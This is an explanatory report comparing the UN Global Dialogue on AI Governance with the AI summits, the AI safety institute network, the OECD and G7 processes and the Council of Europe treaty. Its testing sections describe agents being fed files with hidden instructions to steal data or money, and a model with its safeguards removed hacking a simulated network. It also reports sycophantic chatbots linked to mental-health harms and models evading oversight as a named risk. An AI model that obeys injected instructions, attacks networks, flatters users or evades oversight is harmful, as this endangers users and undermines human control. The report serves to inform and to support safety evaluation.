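# The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance compared with the AI summits and other international forums

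## What is the UN Global Dialogue, and what can it decide?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries should govern artificial intelligence. All 193 UN member states may attend. The General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has one vote, created the Dialogue in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

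Governments already had several places to talk about AI. Different countries had hosted AI summits since 2023, starting with Britain at Bletchley Park. Through its Hiroshima Process, the G7 had written a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had published AI principles in 2019, and the Council of Europe had opened a treaty on AI and human rights to countries inside and outside Europe. Government institutes that test AI models had also formed a network.

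These forums can be compared on five points: who belongs, what they produce, whether the product is binding, what technical capacity supports it, and whether anyone checks that participants keep their commitments. The Dialogue has the widest membership an intergovernmental body can have. Its regular product is a summary that two co-chairs write and states do not negotiate, so it binds nobody. For technical knowledge, it relies on 40 experts who review existing research and have no mandate to test AI systems. Nobody checks afterwards what governments or companies have done, because they are not asked to commit to anything at the meeting. The Dialogue itself therefore decides very little, though what it may lead to in 2027 is less settled.

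### The rules in resolution 79/325

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets the rules for the Dialogue and for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Both fulfil a promise states made in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus after months of negotiation between groups with different priorities. The UN's press record of the session, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, insisted on "robust capacity-building". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Scientific Panel's independence and the role of non-governmental participants in the Dialogue.

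Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets once a year "for up to two days", alongside an existing UN meeting. In 2026 this was the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and in 2027 it will be a UN forum on science and technology for development. Under paragraph 10, the Secretary-General is to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", so the Dialogue has no new budget. Four existing UN offices shared the secretariat for the Geneva meeting, and the Assembly could only encourage states, companies and foundations to pay for participants from developing countries to travel.

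The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. Secretary-General António Guterres renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening in Geneva, but the Dialogue has no authority to take up the issue.

Within civilian AI the resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
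- the interoperability of governance approaches, meaning the ability of different countries' AI rules to work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The opening clause, which applies to all seven items, gives the purpose of the discussions as helping AI serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. Safety is therefore one item on a list framed around development.

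The resolution lists interoperability among the Dialogue's topics, but it names no AI forum outside the UN system and does not instruct the Dialogue to consult such bodies or use their work. This is odd because most international work on making AI rules compatible has taken place outside the UN, at the OECD and the G7 among others. The organisers have made the connection themselves. The UN page on the Dialogue describes it as complementing existing efforts, and the Geneva programme ended with a session titled "Dialogue of Dialogues".

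Paragraph 7 of the resolution covers the Dialogue's written result, a summary drafted by two co-chairs. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developing and one from a developed country, and they also choose the main topics. The resolution provides for no other document. Because states do not negotiate the summary, a government can welcome it without accepting any of its wording. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, conclude that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments. Judging by the resolution's text, they are right, partly because General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations to states, so the Assembly had no binding power to give the Dialogue.

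The UN's own agencies do have one small reporting duty. The UN's inter-agency group on AI was asked to map training and fellowship schemes and report to the Dialogue, as part of a separate UN review of digital policy that ended in December 2025. It presented its first results on the second afternoon in Geneva. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, of which only 87 involved more than one entity. There is no equivalent reporting on what governments or AI companies do.

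### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel supplies the Dialogue's evidence. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN chose the first panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

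Each year the Scientific Panel must write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and present it at the Dialogue. The experts may describe what research shows about a risk or about how well a safeguard works, but they may not tell governments which policy to adopt. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bengio and Ressa declined to make recommendations, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence.

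A second limit is that the Scientific Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The resolution does not give it access to unreleased models or oblige companies to answer its questions, so what it can learn about the most capable systems depends on what developers, testers and academics choose to publish. The Panel must present its findings to the Dialogue, but neither the co-chairs nor the participating governments have to respond to them.

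### Geneva, July 2026

Six months of consultations before the first session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to ITU; most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, grouped the seven subjects into four themes: AI's opportunities and wider implications; bridging divides, which covered capacity gaps and open-source AI; safety and interoperability; and human rights, transparency and human oversight.

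Each theme had its own plenary discussion, and government delegations gave prepared statements in a separate segment. Time was short, since three minutes for each of 163 delegations would alone take about eight hours. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs' stewardship but found that opportunities for direct engagement between governments and everyone else "remained limited".

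Published attendance figures differ. The UN's official web page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, counts delegations from 163 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, also gives 163, along with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 people from "nearly 170 States" and links to a UN page as its source. For comparing memberships, 163 is the safer number because it counts national delegations and the UN was still using it in the autumn, months after the event.

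Whichever count is right, fewer than 193 member states attended. Tanner and colleagues write that "all 193 member states sat at the same table", which conflates the right to attend with actual attendance. Every member state has the right to attend, and no host government can withhold it, but by the UN's own count at least 30 sent no delegation. Attendance also doesn't show how seriously a government took the meeting. The United States, for example, took part only at working level.

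López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September 2026. It runs to 18 pages and identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", whose wording the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
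- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' observations about a debate, and they are general enough that few governments would object to them. The third has less support than it appears to. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights. It saw access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it, as the only recurring theme that could lead to actual commitments. That fits the ranking governments gave in the consultations and the resolution's stated development purpose. The co-chairs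 conceded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in a passage quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### What changes in New York

The second round has a harder task than the first because governments have to agree on something together, which this process has not required before. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. Like the first round's co-chairs, they will organise a two-day meeting and write a summary. Paragraph 8 of the resolution also requires them to consult the member states and seek agreement on "common understandings" about which areas of AI governance most need international attention. The result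 will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

The resolution does not define a "common understanding" or prescribe its form, its length or a rule for deciding when states have agreed. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a June 2025 draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced it with a declaration for states to negotiate. The final text dropped the declaration too, leaving common understandings that the co-chairs must seek through consultations. At each step the negotiators chose something with less formal weight. Even the resolution proposed in June would have been only a recommendation, but it would have had a fixed text that diplomats could cite for years, whereas common understandings may be no more than a few paragraphs attached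 to a letter.

Only governments take part in reaching agreement. Companies and civil society groups may send contributions, which the co-chairs have to take into account along with the summary from Geneva. Paragraph 8 does not mention the Scientific Panel's reports, but the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, urges the new co-chairs to use the experts' work as a guide for the consultations, which they may do but need not. The centre's earlier piece, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argues that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also pulls any agreed text towards the lowest common denominator. If the co-chairs work by consensus, as is usual at the UN, one government could hold up any sentence it objected to.

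The resolution places the review in the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Compact's text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, does the same. Tanner and colleagues write that the review will coincide with the Dialogue's New York session in May 2027, but this cannot be right because May falls within the Assembly's eighty-first session. The Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027, which is possible, though the resolution fixes no month and the Assembly's session lasts a year. Since the review cannot start before September, the co-chairs will have at least four months after the New York session to continue consulting.

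The other disagreement is about how many sessions the Dialogue is certain to hold. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a July 2026 discussion in which some policy experts said that the Scientific Panel has a three-year remit while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet "only once more". But paragraph 5 of the resolution makes the Dialogue annual and sets no end date. Paragraph 6 gives a place and a host event only for 2026 and 2027, with the word "initially". Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide at the review whether the terms of reference of both the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Three years is the term of the Panel's individual experts, not of the Panel itself. Two sessions are therefore scheduled, and a third depends in practice on what governments want by late 2027. More than 500 of the written submissions made before the Geneva session asked for the process to continue.

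## How does it differ from the AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes?

The AI summits have a weaker legal basis than the Dialogue. No treaty or UN resolution created them and no permanent secretariat runs them, so the series continues only if a government volunteers to host the next meeting. The host chooses the theme and the guests, and governments have no right to attend without an invitation, unlike at the Dialogue. Britain capped its 2023 summit at 100 people from about 30 countries with relatively advanced AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Fifteen months later, France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

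The figures in the table below come from the published texts and their lists of names: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the Paris statement (published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), and, for New Delhi, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) and a later count.

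| Summit | Theme | Main text | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China |
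| Paris, February 2025 | Investment in AI and its adoption | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye, Pakistan |

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

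The Bletchley Park summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. The United States and China both accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies in light of it. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed model testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

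The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. South Korea and Britain had widened the theme but kept the leaders' session small. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement, the most specific that governments have agreed to in the series. It describes two kinds of severe risk in some detail: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. The ministers planned to work out thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

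By then the subject had changed. France wanted to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS. The statement dealt with digital divides, jobs and AI's energy use. Participants also reaffirmed their promise to set up the UN Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, and to avoid duplicating other work. China signed. The British government declined, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States also declined, but reportedly because it objected to too much multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Canadian copy of the statement lists 60 signatories, CSIS counted 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*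 gives 64, perhaps because some governments joined late.

The United States and Britain returned as endorsers at New Delhi, and China and Russia also endorsed the declaration. It was released late on Saturday 21 February, a day after many people expected it, Fortune (2026) reported. It then had 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the list to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian embassy's list of 89 names includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Nigeria, which had endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, is on neither list.

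The United States endorsed this declaration, probably because it requires so little of governments, even though the US delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. Governments "take note" of voluntary platforms, charters and playbooks. The passage on risk mentions security and "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "safety" appears nowhere in the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

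Over four summits, the number of endorsers roughly tripled while the governments' promises about frontier AI became vaguer. Wider membership does not fully explain this, since the host also changed the subject each time. But the trend suggests that the Dialogue may also struggle to get firm promises, because it has to find common understandings among more than twice as many states. Even the New Delhi text lists the governments that agreed to its wording, which the Geneva summary does not.

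### The Swiss summit in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the Dialogue meets in New York. It will take place at Palexpo, the exhibition centre where the Dialogue held its first session. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: using AI for prosperity, and making sure that its use is trustworthy and safe. Writing before the Swiss government settled the programme, Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expected a return to safety and security. That now looks half right, since safety is part of one of the two priorities.

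The host government has a lot of control over an AI summit, as the preparations for Geneva in 2027 show. In August 2026 the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, set the summit's direction and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying it out. Swiss ministries are preparing the event, and the Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Other governments, companies and civil society groups can contribute ideas through preliminary events and consultations, but Switzerland decides what to do with them.

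The Swiss envoy Thomas Schneider promised in New Delhi to build on existing forums rather than duplicate them. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he listed the UN's Internet Governance Forum, AI for Good, the OECD and the earlier summits, but did not mention the Dialogue by name. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo, so the summits already have a host for the year after the UN decides whether to continue the Dialogue.

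### What companies promised in Seoul

AI companies made no joint safety promises at the Dialogue, but at the Seoul summit 16 of them, including Zhipu.ai of China, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. They promised accountable internal governance and public transparency about how they handle frontier risks. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

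The promise not to deploy is stronger than anything governments have accepted at a summit. It is also voluntary, and each company decides for itself when a risk is too great. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, welcomed the commitments at the time but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

There is little evidence on whether the companies kept their commitments, and no summit body collects it. At Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given Britain's institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that many signatories of the Seoul commitments had complied, but it gave no count and noted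 that none of the signatories presented its safety framework at the Paris summit. In 2026, Oweke, who has represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, called the implementation of the summits' agreements and pledges "uneven and unclear at best".

An outsider can check whether a company has published a safety framework but not whether its staff follow it. Participants in the July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues complained that they could see little of how leading developers reduce risks internally, beyond the documents the companies choose to release. The record therefore shows at most that many companies published frameworks, and nobody has shown that a company held back a model because of what it promised in Seoul.

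Testers have gained better access to AI models since 2024, largely through agreements between companies and individual governments. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a separate voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, though Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not clearly connect this access to any testing.

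### The network of institutes

The leaders in Seoul also signed a short statement of intent on AI safety science. They wanted their testing institutes to share information about models, monitor incidents and develop evaluations together, and said they aimed to form an international network. The network was formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, where they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

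The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is the group that signed in Seoul, except that Kenya has been added and Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. China has set up its own body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, but it does not belong to the network. Because the network has ten members rather than the UN's 193, it can work on much narrower questions, and the people who take part are technical staff who run tests.

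In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members describe their task as aligning their research, testing and guidance. They cannot order a company to do anything. Their first guidance document, finished in 2026, is for independent testers. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers topics such as choosing a suitable benchmark, making two tests comparable, and drawing out a model's full ability so that a weak test does not make the model look harmless.

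The third of the network's joint tests shows why such guidance matters. Its subject was AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Every member took part except the United States, which is missing from the list of participants. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how Singapore's institute led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two agents tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools so that nothing could go wrong in the real world. There were three kinds of task:

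- a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse
- a user makes an innocent request, but a file that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money
- a user makes an innocent request that is vague or carelessly risky, for example to post a set of messages, one of which contains a password

Two other AI models then judged what the agents had done, and speakers of each language checked the judgements. The dataset contained about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools.

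The agents passed only about 40 percent of the tasks in English. The better agent reached about 57 percent in its best language and the weaker one about 35 percent, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. In an earlier joint test, in which models only held conversations, the top pass rates were around 99 percent. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, so its pass rate does not measure safety alone. The AI judges disagreed with human judges in 23 to 28 percent of cases, and in most languages the AI judges were too lenient. A laboratory that relies on AI judges alone could therefore overestimate how safe its agents are.

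Britain's institute led the other part, which tested hacking skills, and its main lessons were about testing methods. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The agents had run into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. The participants kept all the models anonymous and treated the results as secondary to the methods. Governments can therefore use the exercise to learn how to test an agent, but not to judge whether a particular company's product is safe.

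### What a testing institute can find out

Findings about named models come from the individual institutes. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on recent OpenAI models. To find out whether a model could break into a well-designed company network without help, the testers built a simulated one called Zero Energy. Its design had gone through a security review, and it had no deliberately planted way in.

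GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an older simulated attack set by the AI Security Institute, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. The scores are not directly comparable because the two networks differ, but the models are clearly improving. Britain's cyber security agency responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

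The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what the model is capable of, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version against a company watching for intruders.

Even this limited finding required specialist staff, a purpose-built network and a version of the model without its safeguards, which testers can normally get only from the developer. Delegates at the two-day meeting in Geneva could discuss whether AI makes hacking easier, but they could not measure it. The Scientific Panel can cover the institute's result in its next report, and governments can then discuss it in New York. The institute cannot decide how much of this risk other countries should accept, and most of those countries have no comparable institute.

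### Two scientific reports

The summits also produced a predecessor, and arguably a rival, to the Scientific Panel's report. At Bletchley Park, governments backed a shared assessment of the science on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. More than a hundred people contributed to the first full report, which came out a week before the Paris summit. A second edition followed in February 2026.

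The Panel's preliminary report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, was produced under a General Assembly resolution, while the Safety Report depends on the continued support of the governments that back it. However, those governments made a promise about its use that the UN resolution lacks. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU stated their intention to use such assessments "to guide and align" their policies where appropriate.

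The Panel's scope is also wider than the Safety Report's. The Safety Report covers what advanced AI can do and its risks, which it groups into misuse, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. The Panel covers seven areas, and safety is only part of them. It also deals with uses of AI in society, the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and how well institutions manage the technology. Shorter papers on the environment, on child safety and on which governance measures work are due before its next annual report.

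According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It therefore described the AI divide as a gap in who can influence the technology's development as well as who can use it. These figures are probably the most useful part for developing countries, which had long made this argument in general terms. On safety, the Panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily.

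The two reports overlap considerably. Both discuss disruption to labour markets, biological risks and threats to people's autonomy, as well as deepfake harassment and cyberattacks that are already happening. Both also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. Participants in the July discussion took this as a sign that the international forums are converging on the same list of dangers.

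That may be so, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, and both review much the same published research. His double role does help in practice, because the Panel could start from work that had already taken years. Even where the Panel repeats the Safety Report, governments that were never invited to Bletchley Park have less reason to dismiss its findings as other countries' science, because its members come from all five UN regions and the General Assembly chose them.

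## How does it differ from the G7 process, the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention?

Three international texts from outside the UN set out what governments or developers should do: the OECD AI Principles of 2019, the G7's code of conduct of 2023 and the Council of Europe's convention of 2024. The Dialogue instead ends with a co-chairs' summary of what participants said, and neither scientific report tells governments or companies how to act. The OECD and G7 texts are voluntary. The convention had not entered into force by December 2026, but once it does, it will bind the countries that ratify it.

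### The OECD AI Principles

Japan proposed international talks on AI governance to the G7 and the OECD in 2016, according to Yoichi Iida, chair of the OECD's digital policy committee, in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019 as a recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding.

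Half of the OECD principles text is for anyone who develops or operates AI. It says that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent enough for people to challenge its results, and be robust, secure and safe. It also says that someone should be accountable for how AI works. The other half advises governments to invest in research, support shared data and infrastructure, create suitable rules, prepare workers and cooperate with other countries.

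Ministers revised the OECD principles in May 2024, largely because of generative AI. They added wording on misinformation and the environment, and said that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles then had 47 adherents, including the EU, compared with the UN's 193 members. Some adherents, such as Brazil and Egypt, do not belong to the OECD.

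The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more legal effect than its principles. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition to mean, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Council of Europe used this definition in its convention because, according to its *Explanatory Report* (2024), shared terms make it easier for countries to apply different AI agreements consistently in their own law. Countries that join the convention may add detail to the definition in their own law, but they may not limit its scope. The EU's AI Act has a very similar definition. By sharing a definition, governments achieved a practical form of interoperability before the UN put the subject on the Dialogue's agenda.

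The OECD also has staff who work on AI all year. They keep a database of national AI policies, track investment and computing power, and have developed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. At the New Delhi summit, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that media reports of AI incidents and hazards had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Part of that rise may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. The OECD can use such data to advise governments, but it cannot penalise those that ignore the principles.

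In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that had grown out of G7 discussions in 2020. By June 2025 GPAI had 44 members, including six from outside the OECD, among them India, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

### The Hiroshima Process and its reporting scheme

The 2019 principles contain little practical guidance for developers of powerful models. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the G7 set out to provide it. Leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and issued guiding principles and a code of conduct on 30 October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the research and advocacy group CAIDP. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, in areas such as risk assessment, security, incident reporting and the labelling of AI-generated content.

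Japan set up a Friends Group in May 2024 for governments outside the G7 that support the process. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers welcomed the group's growth among developing countries and the action plan it had announced in March. The group's members can promote the code and help put it into practice, but the G7 finished writing the code before the group existed.

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor voluntary use of the code. After a pilot, the OECD opened a public reporting scheme in February 2025. It works as follows:

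1. An organisation decides to take part. It has to be based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of the conditions in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.
2. It answers a questionnaire about its own practices. The first version had seven subjects, including risk, information security, transparency and safety research.
3. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that the form is complete and that the links work. They do not verify the answers.
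4. The OECD publishes the report in full on its website under the organisation's name, where anyone can read it. Being listed there is not an endorsement or certification, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out.
5. OECD analysts compare the reports in a periodic review, and organisations may update theirs every year.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the form, includes questions on how an organisation classifies risks, how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development, and whether it learns from incident reports, including those from other organisations. A company can choose whether to answer the first two in a few general sentences or in many pages.

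Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had published reports by late April 2025, and the first round ended with 25. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, wrote that the OECD found wide variation in these reports, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to make companies' practices comparable. Many of the companies also said EU legislation influenced how they govern AI, so some of what they reported may owe more to binding law than to the G7 code.

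The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting form on 28 May 2026. The form now has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and it covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD wanted smaller organisations to take part, which should spread good habits, but most of the new reports will contain little about frontier AI. A promise also does not guarantee a report, and organisations had until 1 September to submit one in time for the next review.

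The OECD describes the scheme as a contribution to monitoring the code. It can monitor only what companies choose to write about themselves, but that is still more follow-up than the Seoul commitments or the Dialogue have.

Political support for the scheme is harder to judge. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers, including the American one, commended the new version and called it a key platform for making approaches to AI risk more coherent. They described the aim as "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", while the OECD's announcement a day earlier had used the older phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima Process, according to Tanner and colleagues. On AI, the leaders concentrated on children's safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about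 incidents.

The scheme continues despite the omission, because the OECD runs it and companies can submit reports at any time. But the omission suggests that the process is now mainly a matter for ministers and officials. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have a large say in whether leaders return to the process.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention covers AI systems, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

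The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI. These include documenting the risks and, where appropriate, requiring tests before a system's first use. If a system could significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that relevant information is recorded and that people can use it to contest a decision and lodge a complaint. They must also consider whether any uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium.

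These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. The rules for other companies are a compromise. A government must address the risks these companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. The Explanatory Report says that voluntary measures can be enough. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

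There are three further limits:

- A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law. Ordinary police work remains covered.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what happens inside an AI laboratory before a model's release therefore falls outside the treaty.

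Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from the available negotiating documents that the negotiations had lowered the level of protection. The final text's many phrases such as "as appropriate" are consistent with that conclusion. But even the weaker duties are legal obligations, which no summit declaration or G7 code creates.

Governments that ratify the convention must report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, first within two years and then periodically. They must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but the convention sets no penalties. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, thought the lack of strict enforcement criteria could limit the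 convention's effect.

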